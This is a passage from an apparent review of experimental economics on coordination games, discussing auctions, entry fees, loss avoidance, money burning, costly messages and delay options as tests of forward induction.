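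In the median-effort game, an auction took every group to the best equilibrium, and an entry fee moved groups to better ones. However, the fee also helped when players had no choice about paying it, and in that case paying is not evidence of what a player plans to do.

### What a price can rule out

In the median-effort game from the first section, if all players choose the same number, each earns $0.60 plus 10 cents per step of effort. A player can earn slightly more than that if the median is one step above their own choice. The table shows what happens if a place in the game costs $1.16.

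| Own effort | Payoff if everyone chooses it | Most it can ever pay | Best result after paying $1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 1.30 | +0.14 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.25 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.15 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.05 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.41 |

Someone who chooses to pay the $1.16 and then picks 5 or less will lose money whatever the others do. A rational player who pays must therefore be planning to pick 6 or 7. If all the players believe this about each other, they expect a median of 6 or 7, so their own best choice is also 6 or 7.

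Once a player has paid the price, it doesn't change which effort is best, because the money is gone either way. It can only change what players expect of each other. Players must still choose between efforts of 6 and 7, and 7 is better only if the median is more likely to be 7 than 6. But at any price above $1.25, only an effort of 7 can earn the money back.

Forward induction can explain why a high auction price leads to high effort, but not why the bidders, who set the price themselves, bid it that high. If everyone expects a median of 4, they bid up to $1.00, pay it, choose 4 and break even, as they expected. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that the same can happen at any of the seven equilibria, and that all seven outcomes are consistent with forward induction.

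### Eighteen bidders for nine places

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993), in *Asset Markets as an Equilibrium Selection Mechanism*, auctioned the nine places in their median-effort game among 18 people. The asking price rose step by step, and people held up cards for as long as they were willing to pay it. Anyone who dropped out could not return.

If exactly nine people remained, they all paid the current price. If a price rise left fewer than nine, the experimenters filled the remaining places by lot from those who had just dropped out, and all nine winners paid the previous price. No winner paid more than they had shown they were willing to pay. The experimenters announced the price before the winners chose their efforts and announced the median effort afterwards. They then held a new auction for the next round. Each group of 18 played 10 to 15 rounds.

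Without an auction, all six groups in the earlier experiment settled on inefficient equilibria, and only 15% of first choices were 7. With the auction, all eight groups bid the price so high that only the efficient equilibrium could repay it (above $1.20 with the payoffs in the table). They then converged on that equilibrium within three to five rounds. Crawford reports that players seldom bid more than their own effort could have earned back, and never after the first few rounds.

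The winners gained little from coordinating so well. A winner who paid $1.25 and earned $1.30 kept 5 cents, while a player in a group that settled on 4 without an auction kept $1. The auction made the game more efficient only if one counts the price as a transfer to the experimenters, who were the sellers.

### Optimists, learning and inference

An auction also changes who plays. People who expect a high median will bid more, so the winners are the more optimistic half of the group. They choose higher efforts, which raises the median even if nobody infers anything from the price.

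Here is an invented example. Suppose that the 18 bidders start with these expectations, and that each is willing to pay what they expect to earn:

| Median they expect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If all 18 played, the median would be 4. In the auction, once the price passes $1.00, only the seven people who expect 5 or more remain. Two of the four who expect 4 win the last two places by lot, and all nine winners pay $1.00. They choose 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, so the median is 5.

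All 18 then hear that the median was 5. Those who expected less become more optimistic, and the next auction again picks the most optimistic half. The median can keep rising this way as long as people still disagree about what to expect.

Forward induction could speed this up. When a winner who expected 4 hears that the price was $1.00, they learn that no other winner expects less than 4. Some of the others probably expect more, so the winner may choose 5 before seeing any results.

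Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *What Price Coordination?*, built a model to measure these effects. In their model, players start with different expectations, and after each round they move part of the way toward the latest median. Players also interpret that median slightly differently, and the model represents these differences as random variation that shrinks with experience.

This random variation can push a group up or down, depending on whose choice determines the payoffs. In a median-effort game without an auction, choices that are too high and too low roughly cancel out, so the group tends to stay near its starting point. In a minimum-effort game, the lowest of 15 choices is typically well below the average, and players keep adjusting toward it. Using estimates from the 1990 experiment, Crawford calculates that average effort in the large groups started at about 5.5 and should have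 fallen to about 1.1 or lower, which is close to what happened.

The auction instead pushes choices upward, because the median of the nine most optimistic people out of 18 is the fifth-highest expectation in the whole group. It works roughly as if all 18 people played and the choice three quarters of the way up the group determined the payoffs. Crawford and Broseta estimated that the resulting upward drift, which combines the selection of optimists with learning, produced about half of the improvement, and they attributed the other half to forward induction.

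The estimate depends on their model of how people learn, and it comes from eight groups that all used the same auction. The half that they attribute to forward induction reflects how players responded to the price, whether or not they reasoned as the theory describes. At a price of $1.25, for example, people might choose 7 because it is the only equilibrium in which nobody loses money, without thinking about why the others chose to pay.

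### What if nobody can refuse the fee?

Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, separated these explanations by charging a fee that some players could refuse and others could not. Without a fee, players at first chose inefficient equilibria. When the experimenters then charged a fee large enough to make those equilibria lose money, players coordinated on better ones.

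When players could sit out instead of paying, the improvement was consistent with forward induction. But coordination also improved when everyone had to pay. Forward induction can't explain that, because a player who has to pay gives up no alternative, so the others can't infer from the payment what that player intends to do.

In theory, a compulsory fee should have no effect. It lowers every payoff by the same amount, so the best replies and the equilibria stay the same. *Payoff Levels, Loss Avoidance, and Equilibrium Selection in Games with Multiple Equilibria*, which reports a later experiment, notes that game theorists typically assume such changes don't matter. That assumption follows from the theory if the payoffs measure everything players care about, but when the payoffs are amounts of money, only an experiment can show whether it holds.

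Cachon and Camerer's explanation is loss avoidance, in which players expect others to avoid strategies that are certain to lose money. If everyone has to pay $1.16 in the median-effort game, choosing 5 or less means a certain loss, while 6 or 7 might bring a gain. A player who expects the others to choose 6 or 7 for this reason should do the same, even with no particular dislike of losses.

In *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, Rydval and Ortmann quote two versions of loss avoidance from Cachon and Camerer. In the first, players avoid strategies that are certain to lose money, and in the second, they avoid strategies that would lose money in equilibrium. With a fee of $1.22, the first version leaves only 6 and 7, because a player who chooses 6 can still make 3 cents if the median is 7. The second leaves only 7, because everyone would lose 2 cents if they all chose 6.

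Loss avoidance and forward induction lead to the same choices here, but for different reasons. Under forward induction, a player reasons that the others could have stayed out, so they must be planning to choose high numbers. Under loss avoidance, players expect that nobody will want to choose a number that is bound to lose. An optional fee allows both kinds of reasoning and also lets pessimists leave, while a compulsory fee allows only loss avoidance.

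### Why the minimum-effort game was different

According to Rydval and Ortmann's summary, loss avoidance helped groups start on better equilibria in the minimum-effort game only when combined with forward induction, that is, when players could refuse the fee. Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia (2016), in *Bidding with money or action plans?*, describe Cachon and Camerer's evidence on this game as very limited, so the contrast between the minimum-effort and median-effort games is less certain than the median-effort result itself.

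Still, there is good reason to expect a principle that most people follow to work better in the median game than in the minimum game. Suppose each member of a group of nine independently has a 90% chance of avoiding the efforts that are certain to lose money. The median will be above those efforts if at least five members avoid them, which is almost certain (99.9%). The minimum will be above them only if all nine do, and the chance of that is 39%.

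A compulsory fee also leaves a pessimist with a sensible reason to choose a low number. With the payoffs from Van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game and a fee of $1.16, a player loses 46 cents for certain by choosing 1, but loses $1.06 by choosing 7 if anyone else chooses 1. A player who doubts that the others will choose high numbers will prefer the smaller loss, and everyone else knows that the group may include such a player.

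If the fee is optional, a pessimistic player can stay out and lose nothing. Paying $1.16 and then choosing 1 no longer makes sense for anyone, so those who pay have much more reason to trust each other. This forward induction argument is stronger here than loss avoidance because players can avoid the loss by staying out.

An optional fee also sorts players, as an outside option does, because the people most likely to choose 1 stay out. If nobody replaces them, the group is smaller, which makes coordination easier in a minimum-effort game. Forward induction can therefore explain at most the difference in results between optional and compulsory fees, and sorting probably accounts for some of that difference.

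### Loss avoidance in pairs

Cachon and Camerer suggested that losses might also lead people to the efficient equilibrium in a stag hunt. Rydval and Ortmann tested this in Prague with four versions of the same game. In each version, a player needs to be about 57% confident that their partner will take the risky action to justify taking it too. Payoffs are in Czech koruna, at about 30 to the dollar.

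| Both take the risk | Only you take the risk | You play safe | Players who took the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 50 | 48% |
| 20 | −50 | −10 | 58% |
| 240 | 30 | 150 | 47.5% |
| 60 | −150 | −30 | 47.5% |

The second game subtracts 60 from every payoff in the first, so playing safe now means a certain loss. The share of risky choices rose by a statistically significant 10 percentage points. About 19% of participants played safe in the first game and took the risk in the second, while 9% did the opposite. The rest made the same choice in both games.

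The certain loss made no difference in the last two games, where payoffs are three times as large. Rydval and Ortmann think the prospect of losing 150 deterred players. Players who expect others to avoid a certain loss may still fear a large loss themselves, and the two effects can cancel out.

Even the effect at low stakes is modest compared with what an auction did in the median-effort game. But loss avoidance had little chance to build up in this experiment, because participants made each choice once and learned nothing about what others had done, whereas the bidders saw a new price and a new median every round. Rydval and Ortmann also paid only about 15% of the pairs, drawn at random after everyone had chosen. These pairs got a starting sum on top of their gain or loss in the game, which may have made the losses feel less real. Without that sum, participants could have lost their own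 money, so Rydval and Ortmann would have had to let them opt out, and anyone who stayed would then have signaled that they expected to gain.

### When bidders pay too much

Sherstyuk and colleagues auctioned places in the minimum-effort game in sessions at the University of Hawaii and at Novosibirsk State Technical University in Russia. Eight people competed for four places in each of 15 rounds. The payoffs, in points, were those of Van Huyck and colleagues, so each player earned 130 if all four chose 7 and 70 if all four chose 1.

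The researchers compared the auction with ordinary groups of four and with a lottery for the places. In two further versions, all eight people proposed an effort level and the four with the highest proposals played for free. The winners had to keep to their proposals in one version and could revise them in the other. Efficiency here is the group's total payoff, before subtracting any price, as a share of the maximum.

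| How players got their places | Average lowest effort | Average effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2.79 | 3.63 | 61% |
| Lottery | 3.11 | 4.55 | 59% |
| Auction | 4.28 | 5.41 | 70% |
| Proposals, open to revision | 5.33 | 6.39 | 79% |
| Binding proposals | 6.97 | 6.99 | 100% |

The auction raised the lowest effort compared with ordinary groups, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the difference from the lottery was not significant. With an auction, groups reached the efficient equilibrium in 28% of rounds, and the lowest effort was 1 in 21% of rounds.

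The winning bidders also lost about 20 points per round, because they paid an average of 112 points and earned only 91 in the game. Only the equilibria at efforts 6 and 7 would have covered that price, so if players had followed either forward induction or loss avoidance, the lowest effort should have been at least 6, but it averaged 4.28.

Even in sessions where people had already played 15 rounds under one of the other rules, the average price was 103 and winners still lost about 14 points per round. Sherstyuk and colleagues think the complexity of the auction is the most likely reason.

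If some people overbid, for example by paying 112 and then choosing 3, a high price is weaker evidence that the winners plan a high effort. Careless entries caused much the same problem in Bonn. Van Huyck and colleagues' bidders rarely overbid, so their prices were better evidence of planned effort.

The difference between the two experiments probably comes more from the rule that determined payoffs than from the amount of competition, since both had two bidders for every place. In the median-effort auction, the person who determined the payoffs was well above the middle of all the bidders in optimism. In the minimum-effort auction, that person was the least optimistic of the four winners, who was only the fourth most optimistic of eight bidders and so close to the middle. On Crawford and Broseta's reasoning, selecting optimists should then stop the usual slide toward low effort without raising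 effort much. Crawford had similarly warned in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection* (1998) that a moderately competitive auction might not be enough for large groups.

Other experiments have found that markets do little to improve coordination in minimum-effort games. Sherstyuk and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Fan and Kwasnica in which an auction did not produce the efficient equilibrium, although its prices accurately predicted how well groups would coordinate. They also cite a 2011 study by Kogan and colleagues in which asset markets sometimes made coordination worse by adding to players' uncertainty about each other.

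The binding proposals succeeded even though places had no price. If all eight people propose the same low effort, each has an even chance of a place. Raising the proposal by one step makes the place certain and costs at most 10 points, while even the worst equilibrium pays 70. Everyone therefore has a reason to propose more than the others until they all propose 7.

The revisable proposals are a more useful comparison for forward induction. They were free, and because everyone proposed 7 in every round, they gave no information about individual plans and did not select the optimists. Two of the five groups still went straight to the efficient equilibrium, and average effort was at least as high as with the auction. Everyone naming 7 may have been enough to make it a focal point.

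### How much is left for forward induction?

Crawford and Broseta's estimate of one half is best treated as an upper limit for the median-effort auction. It includes any tendency to choose a higher effort after a higher price, and Cachon and Camerer found this tendency even when nobody had chosen to pay, so loss avoidance could account for much of that half.

A direct test would be to pick nine people at random and make them pay the price that bidders reached in another session. If these nine did as well as the auction winners, the price alone would explain the result. If they did worse, the gap would show how much of the auction's success came from letting people decide whether to pay, but it would include the effects of both forward induction and the selection of optimists.

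The minimum-effort game offers better evidence that forward induction has some effect, because an optional fee helped there and a compulsory one did not. But that evidence is limited, and the later auctions show how easily the effect disappears when people pay more than they can hope to earn back. Forward induction could plausibly account for anywhere from very little to about half of the improvement in the median-effort auction.

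## Does burning money or paying for a message work as a signal?

A player who burns money publicly gives up part of their own payoff and then plays the same game as before, whereas a player who pays an entry fee gets a place in the game in return. According to forward induction, burning money can still be useful, because only someone who expects to do well in the game would do it. Theorists have also concluded that a player can gain from being able to burn money without burning any.

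### How an unused option can settle the game

Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel proved this in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992). Take the battle of the sexes in which X pays Row 3 and Column 1, Y pays Row 1 and Column 3, and a mismatch pays nothing. Before they play, Row can burn 1, and Column sees whether Row has done so. Each player has four plans, because Column can reply differently to a Row who burns and a Row who keeps the money:

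| | Column: always X | Column: X if Row keeps, Y if Row burns | Column: Y if Row keeps, X if Row burns | Column: always Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: keep, then X** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: keep, then Y** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Row: burn, then X** | 2, 1 | −1, 0 | 2, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Row: burn, then Y** | −1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 3 |

Iterated weak dominance solves this game in five rounds:

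1. Remove "burn, then Y" for Row. It pays 0 at best, while "keep, then X" never pays less than 0 and can pay 3.
2. Remove both of Column's plans that answer burning with Y. A Row who burns will now play X, so Column should play X too.
3. Remove "keep, then Y" for Row. It pays at most 1, and Row can now be sure of 2 by burning and playing X.
4. Remove Column's plan to play Y if Row keeps the money. Row plays X in both of the plans that remain.
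5. Remove "burn, then X" for Row. Column will play X either way, so Row gets 3 by keeping the money and only 2 by burning it.

Row keeps the money and both play X, which is Row's favorite equilibrium. The chance to burn in effect gives Row an outside option worth 2. When Row doesn't use it, Column should conclude that Row expects more than 2, and only X can pay that much.

The amount burned matters, as the amount does with an outside option. Row can average 0.75 without burning, whatever Column does, so if burning cost less than 0.25, "burn, then Y" could pay more than that and the first step would fail. If burning cost more than 2, burning and playing X would pay less than 1, and the third step would fail.

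Many people find the conclusion hard to believe. Column has to infer a precise intention from Row's decision not to burn money, even though Row would also do nothing if they had never thought of burning it. To make that inference, Column has to work out what Row expected Column to do after a burn that never happened. This argument has five steps, and many players in the outside-option experiments wouldn't rely on an argument with three.

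The argument's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with one of its assumptions. It concludes that no rational Row burns money, but it requires Column to assume that a Row who does burn money had a good reason. If Column instead treats the burn as a mistake, Row can no longer count on the 2 in the third step, and the rest of the argument doesn't follow.

Ben-Porath and Dekel also noted that the elimination loses its power when both players can burn money. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to think of a situation in which only one of two people could do so.

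### The same advantage with nothing to burn

In *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, Huck and Müller (2005) let one player burn money before a battle of the sexes and presented the game in two ways. In the tree version, the second player saw whether the first had burned money before both chose their actions. In the table version, each player picked a complete plan from a table like the one above. The five steps are the same in both versions because they depend only on the payoffs from complete plans.

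The effect of the option to burn money depended heavily on how the game was presented. The option gave the first mover no advantage when the game was shown as a table, but when it was shown as a tree, play moved toward the first mover's favorite equilibrium, although first movers burned money only about 6% of the time. The result with the tree looks like what Ben-Porath and Dekel predicted, and Blume and colleagues count it as support for that prediction.

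But Huck and Müller also ran a control in which the amount burned was zero. The first mover still made a visible choice before the game, and both options led to a battle of the sexes with the same payoffs. First movers had a similar advantage here.

Forward induction can't explain that advantage, because a player who gives up nothing makes no sacrifice that could reveal their plans. Suppose (with invented numbers) that first movers get their favorite equilibrium in 40% of pairs when nothing happens before the game, in 70% when they can burn money, and in 68% when they can "burn" zero. Moving first would then account for 28 points of the 30-point improvement, leaving at most 2 for forward induction. Without the zero-burning control, all 30 points could be mistaken for an effect of forward induction.

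Huck and Müller suggest that moving first, even with a meaningless choice, draws attention to what the first mover wants. An outside option too small to reveal anything seems to create the same kind of focal point. Experimenters have tested a purer form of this idea by hiding the first move.

The control doesn't prove that nobody used forward induction. If moving first already persuades most people to give way, a second reason to do so can't add much. Huck and Müller's first movers also burned money so rarely that their experiment gives little evidence about how people respond when someone does burn it. In a 2013 experiment on markets for expert services, Beck and colleagues found that players gained nothing from the option to burn money, whether they used it or not. They weren't surprised that the unused option had no effect, since such an effect requires a lot of reasoning, but they were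 puzzled that burning money didn't help either.

### Firms that pay early

In the market-entry game that Brandts and colleagues ran in Barcelona, paying half the cost early is a similar signal, because a firm that pays early and then stays out loses 30. The researchers were interested in an old idea from industrial economics, that established firms invest in capacity to deter rivals. Avinash Dixit modeled this formally in 1980, allowing only the incumbent to invest in advance. Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey argued in 1996 that if the entrant can also invest early, and both firms can recover part of the cost, forward induction implies that the entrant wins the market. The experiment in which incumbents won three times as often as entrants was based on this later model.

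Brandts and colleagues also tested Dixit's version, with 36 other participants. Forward induction and the idea that the first mover should win both favor the incumbent here, and the incumbent had the market to itself in 69% of games, against 8% for the entrant. Yet incumbents paid early only 42% of the time, and when they didn't, they still had the market to themselves in 56% of games. Paying early and then competing would have earned them about 103 on average, compared with 80 for competing without it. Many incumbents therefore passed up a profitable signal, perhaps because they thought they didn't need it.

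When both firms could pay early, the incumbent was alone in the market in 45% of games and the entrant in 15%. Both competed in 27% and neither did in 13%. How often they competed depended on who had already paid:

| Who paid early | Incumbents who competed | Entrants who competed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incumbent | 92% | 23% |
| Neither | 72% | 36% |
| Both | 46% | 63% |
| Only the entrant | 51% | 87% |

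A firm that has paid early might compete more often simply because it always meant to, so the other firm's response is the better test. If the entrant had paid, the share of incumbents that competed fell from 72% to 51% among those that had not paid early themselves, and from 92% to 46% among those that had. Brandts and colleagues concluded that forward induction affected most participants' behavior, even though the entrant rarely won.

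Both findings can hold because a signal can change people's behavior, but too little to be worth sending. An entrant that was the only firm to pay early still faced a competing incumbent about half the time. If it competed, it earned about 59 on average (120 × 0.49), slightly less than the 60 it could have earned by staying out from the start. Entrants paid early in only 19% of games. Nobody paid early in 61% of games, and in those games most players seem to have relied on the idea that the first mover should win.

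Incumbents that ignored an entrant's early payment and competed could expect to earn about 15, compared with 60 for staying out, because 87% of the entrants that paid early went on to compete. But this situation came up so seldom that the mistake reduced overall earnings only slightly. The incumbents' most common plan, to pay nothing early and compete whatever the entrant did, earned an average of 64 per round. Staying out when the entrant had paid would have raised this to 71. The most profitable plan was to pay early and compete regardless, which earned 82.

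Incumbents therefore had little reason to change as they gained experience. Players mostly avoided plans that are dominated from the start, so the first round of elimination described them fairly well. The second round did not, because it removes plans that were popular and that earned well against the entrants incumbents met. Brandts and colleagues also showed mathematically that such outcomes can persist even if players keep moving toward plans that earn more.

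The experiment may have understated the effect of paying early, because participants had to write down their responses in advance instead of reacting to a payment they had just seen. It also had no version in which neither firm could pay early. The closest comparison is the games in which neither firm paid early, but those firms had chosen not to. In those games, the incumbent was alone in the market 48% of the time and the entrant 12%.

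### Making the inference easier

People might respond to burned money if they found the game easier to understand. Researchers in Wrocław, Poland, tested this in an experiment published in 2019. In it, 96 students chose between a large and a small set of shapes on a screen. Instead of reading payoffs from a table, they could move icons to see what any pair of choices would earn. They played 16 practice rounds before anyone could burn money.

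Before any burning, the payoffs in one version were as follows, with the first mover's payoff first:

| | Second mover: large | Second mover: small |
|---|---|---|
| **First mover: large** | 3, 3 | 6, 5 |
| **First mover: small** | 4, 7 | 3, 1 |

As in a battle of the sexes, each player wants to take the large set while the other takes the small one. The first mover can burn 1, which lowers all of the first mover's payoffs by 1. A first mover who keeps the money is guaranteed at least 3. After burning, the small set pays the first mover at most 3, so burning makes sense only for someone who hopes to get 5 from the large set. The guaranteed 3 works much like an outside option, which players seem to find easier to reason about.

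In the control, the first mover pressed one of two keys without knowing which would burn the money. They still moved first and sometimes lost 1, but the loss revealed nothing about their plans. This is a closer control than Huck and Müller's because it keeps the timing and payoffs the same and removes only the intention.

First movers who could choose whether to burn money did so in 37.5% of rounds. Pairs reached the first mover's preferred equilibrium in 38% of the rounds in which the first mover burned money and in 12% of the rounds in which the first mover did not. Across all these rounds, first movers got their preferred equilibrium more often than in the practice rounds, when both players moved at once. First movers in the control did not get it more often than in the practice rounds, so moving first did not help by itself.

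Second movers were also significantly more likely to give way after a deliberate burn than after an accidental one. Sorting could explain why first movers who burned money then went for the large set more often, since bolder players may have been more willing to burn it, but it can't explain why their partners gave way.

These results support the first two steps of Ben-Porath and Dekel's argument much better than the rest. The full argument predicts that nobody will burn money and that first movers will always get their favorite outcome. More than a third of first movers burned money, and most of those who did still didn't get their favorite outcome. First movers who kept their money got it in 12% of rounds, only slightly more often than the 8% for those in the control whose money survived by chance.

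Second movers may even have taken not burning as a sign that the first mover would settle for less, which is the opposite of the conclusion the fourth step requires. When first movers chose not to burn, pairs reached the second mover's favorite outcome in 50% of rounds, compared with 41% in the practice rounds. The students had more experience by then, which could also explain the difference.

The researchers also tracked the eye movements of one student in each session. As second movers, these students looked at the option the first mover had rejected in 62.5% of rounds when the choice was deliberate, but in only 14% when it was random. In the deliberate rounds where they looked, the first mover's favorite outcome occurred 4% of the time without burning and 69% with it. This fits forward induction well, but the percentages appear to come from only 27 and 13 rounds. The students who looked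 may also have been those who understood the game best.

It isn't clear how much the simpler presentation contributed. The payoffs were unequal, and first movers had done worse in the practice rounds than people usually do in a battle of the sexes. They therefore had more to gain from burning money than Huck and Müller's first movers did.

### Messages that players don't need to send

In a stag hunt, burning money should be easier to accept as a signal because both players want it to succeed. Suppose only Row can burn 0.5 in the 4, 3, 0 game. Burning and then playing safe pays 2.5, less than the 3 Row could get for certain, so if Row burns, Row must intend to take the risk. If Column responds by taking it too, Row gets 3.5. If Row keeps the money, Row must then be hoping for more than 3.5, which also means taking the risk. Both players should therefore take the risk without Row having to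 burn anything.

The argument fails if Column can burn money too. Row might burn 0.5 hoping that Column will do the same, but plan to play safe if Column doesn't. Column then can't be sure that Row will take the risk after burning money.

Blume and colleagues tested this two-sided case in Pittsburgh with 250 people, who played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners. Each player chose between a safe action, which always paid 800, and a risky one, which paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Before each game, each player could send a message naming the action they intended to take. A message cost 0, 10, 100 or 300, depending on the session, and in the control nobody could send one.

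When a message costs 10 or 100, the equilibrium-based versions of forward induction still rule out the outcome in which both players stay silent and play safe. Suppose everyone expects that outcome, which gives each player 800. If Bob unexpectedly pays 100 to send a message, Ann should infer that he hopes to end up with more than 800. He can do that only by choosing the risky action, so she should choose it too. Bob therefore gains by sending the message.

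If both players are expected to pay for messages and then choose the risky action, each earns 900. A player who stays silent instead must be hoping to earn more than that, which again suggests they will choose the risky action, so neither player needs to pay. If both stay silent and choose the risky action, each earns 1,000, and no message could improve on that. Among the equilibria in which nobody randomises, this is the only outcome that survives this reasoning.

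A message that costs 300 is useless, because even if it succeeds, the sender is left with only 700. A free message doesn't reveal the sender's plan the way a paid one can, because the sender can play safe afterwards without losing anything. People might still believe it, as they did in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment.

| Cost of a message | Players who announced the risky action | Risky choices, first round | Risky choices, all rounds |
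|---|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 53% | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 90% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 79% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 80% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 56% | 28% |

Even a cost of 10, or 1% of the best payoff, stopped most people from sending messages. But people facing this cost still took the risk almost as often as those who could send messages for free. The messages they did send explain only part of this. When neither player sent a message, people still took the risk 76% of the time if messages cost 10 and 72% if they cost 100, but only 23% if they cost 300.

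The sessions with the 300 cost are the most useful comparison. They had the same message stage, and players stayed silent even more often, but they had no sensible way to use a message. If the message stage alone had made the efficient equilibrium stand out, it should have done so here too, but none of these five sessions had more than 30% risky choices overall. The sessions without messages are a less reliable benchmark, since there were only three and players in one of them took the risk 85% of the time.

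The difference appeared in the first round, so players didn't need to learn this from experience. Among pairs in which nobody sent a message in that round, the risky action was 22 percentage points more common than in the control when a message cost 10, and 24 points more common when it cost 100. Only the second difference is significant at the 5% level. Some of the gap could come from sorting, because people who choose not to send a message may differ from people who never had the choice.

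Most players didn't treat silence as a bad sign, even though a partner who meant to take the risk could have spent 10 to say so. Blume and colleagues suggest that players knew messages would work, and so took silence to mean that their partner thought a message was unnecessary. They found that neither level-k reasoning nor a standard model of players who make random errors could explain the results.

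When a message cost 10, players in silent pairs who trusted their partner and took the risk earned 809 on average, barely more than the 800 they could have earned by playing safe. When a message cost 100, they earned 891. In the control, where messages were impossible, players who took the risk earned 719 and would have done better to play safe.

### When one message isn't enough

The argument for staying silent holds only when there are two players. If Ann receives a message from Bob, she knows what she needs to know, because Bob's choice is the only other one that affects her. In a minimum-effort game with nine players, someone who receives one message still has to wonder about the other seven. The receivers may all believe the sender will choose high effort and still doubt each other, so the sender can't count on the message to change the outcome.

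Kriss, Blume and Weber (2016), in *Coordination with decentralized costly communication*, studied groups of nine in this kind of game. Earlier experiments had shown that groups coordinate well when every member sends a free message before every game. Kriss and colleagues made messages voluntary and charged for them. As in the stag hunt, people sent few messages, but the lack of messages reduced coordination and efficiency more than it had there.

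One reason may be that people don't realize how much a large group needs communication. Blume and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Fehr in which two groups of three were about to merge and could vote to pay for communication first. The groups rarely voted to pay, and the merged groups failed to coordinate. Another reason may be that people hope somebody else will pay. In a 2013 experiment by Andersson and Holm, two players deciding whether to enter a market could send costly messages. The messages helped them coordinate, but players often held back, hoping the other would send one.

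## Does an option to wait produce efficient coordination?

An option to wait could suit larger groups better than costly messages do, since it costs nothing and every player can use it. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023), in *Coordination via delay*, added this option to a group stag hunt. Efficient coordination rose from 14% to above 60% among players who kept the same partners. It also rose when partners changed every round, but those players didn't earn significantly more.

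### Waiting instead of playing safe

The game has two periods. In period 0, each player either takes the safe action, which is final, or waits. In period 1, those who waited learn whether anyone has taken the safe action, then choose between the safe and risky actions. A bank run has a similar structure, because depositors can withdraw now or wait, and those who withdraw are unlikely to redeposit the money during the crisis.

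With two players and the 4, 3, 0 payoffs, each player has five possible plans. One is to play safe at once, and the other four are to wait and then respond to what the partner did. Two of these four take the risk even after the partner has played safe, which pays 0 instead of 3. Iterated weak dominance removes these two first, leaving three plans. One of the three, called "conditional" here, is to wait and then take the risk only if the partner has also waited.

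| | Column: safe at once | Column: wait, then safe | Column: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: safe at once** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Row: wait, then safe** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 0 |
| **Row: conditional** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second step removes "wait, then safe." This plan gives Row 3 whatever Column does, and so does playing safe at once. The two plans differ only in what happens to a Column who follows the conditional plan. If Row plays safe at once, Column finds out, plays safe too and gets 3, but if Row waits first, Column takes the risk and gets 0. Jin and colleagues assume that players give others' payoffs a positive weight too small to outweigh any gain of their own, so Row prefers to play safe at once.

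The third step removes "safe at once." Anyone who waits must now be following the conditional plan. That plan earns 3 against a partner who plays safe at once and 4 against a partner who waits, so it never does worse than playing safe at once and sometimes does better. Both players therefore wait and then take the risk. This step requires each player to believe that the other also avoids pointless harm. If Row thinks Column might wait and then play safe, Row has to worry about getting 0.

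If players cared only about their own payoffs, the argument would stop after the first step. If they slightly enjoyed hurting others, the second step would remove "safe at once" instead, leaving two plans that form the original stag hunt.

The forward induction argument worked without this extra assumption when Row had an outside option of 3.5, because a Row who turned that down and then played safe would lose 0.5. A player who waits and then plays safe still gets 3 and gives up only the chance to warn their partner, so waiting is a weaker signal than turning down money.

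A small charge for waiting would make the signal stronger, but Jin and colleagues note that efficient coordination would no longer be guaranteed. Suppose waiting costs 0.1. Waiting and then playing safe would always earn 2.9, so even a selfish player would rather play safe at once. But the conditional plan would also earn 2.9 against a partner who plays safe at once, so the third step would fail. A player who trusts the signal should still wait if the chance that the partner will wait too is above 10%, a much lower threshold than the usual 75%.

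Subgame perfection doesn't guarantee efficient coordination even when waiting is free. If both players wait, they face the original simultaneous stag hunt, which still has two equilibria. Taking the risk against a partner who plays safe wouldn't help the partner, so the assumption about avoiding harm makes no difference here. It is therefore subgame-perfect for everyone to play safe at once, for everyone to wait and then play safe, or for everyone to follow the conditional plan. To rule out the second outcome, players have to ask why someone who meant to play safe hadn't already done so.

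### Four players in Shanghai

Jin and colleagues tested this with groups of four students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. If all four took the risk, each earned 55. If only some did, those who took it earned 5. The safe action always paid 45. In the simultaneous game, taking the risk therefore has the higher expected payoff only if a player is more than 80% sure that all three others will take it, or about 93% sure of each if they choose independently.

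In the main comparison, 21 groups played the simultaneous game and 21 had the option to wait. Each group stayed together for 15 rounds. Players with the option wrote down in advance what they would do after each possible message.

Groups coordinated efficiently in 14% of rounds without the option to wait and in more than 60% with it. Average payoffs rose from 42.4 to 49.6, which closed more than half of the gap to the maximum of 55. Without the option, players would have earned more by always playing safe.

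More than 70% of players followed the conditional plan in every round. On average, 15% played safe at once and 10% waited and then played safe. Subgame perfection allows all three plans, so it can't explain why one was so popular. A belief that others were equally likely to follow any of the three can't explain it either. In the two-player game above, someone with that belief would average 2.33 from the conditional plan, compared with 3 from playing safe. Most players seem to have expected that people who waited would take the risk.

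Some players may also have waited out of curiosity. In the main version, players who took the safe action at once didn't find out whether others had done the same, and 92% of players waited in the first round. When Jin and colleagues showed everyone the number of safe choices, whether or not they had waited, only 77% waited at first. Waiting soon became as common in those groups, and their overall rate of efficient coordination was about the same.

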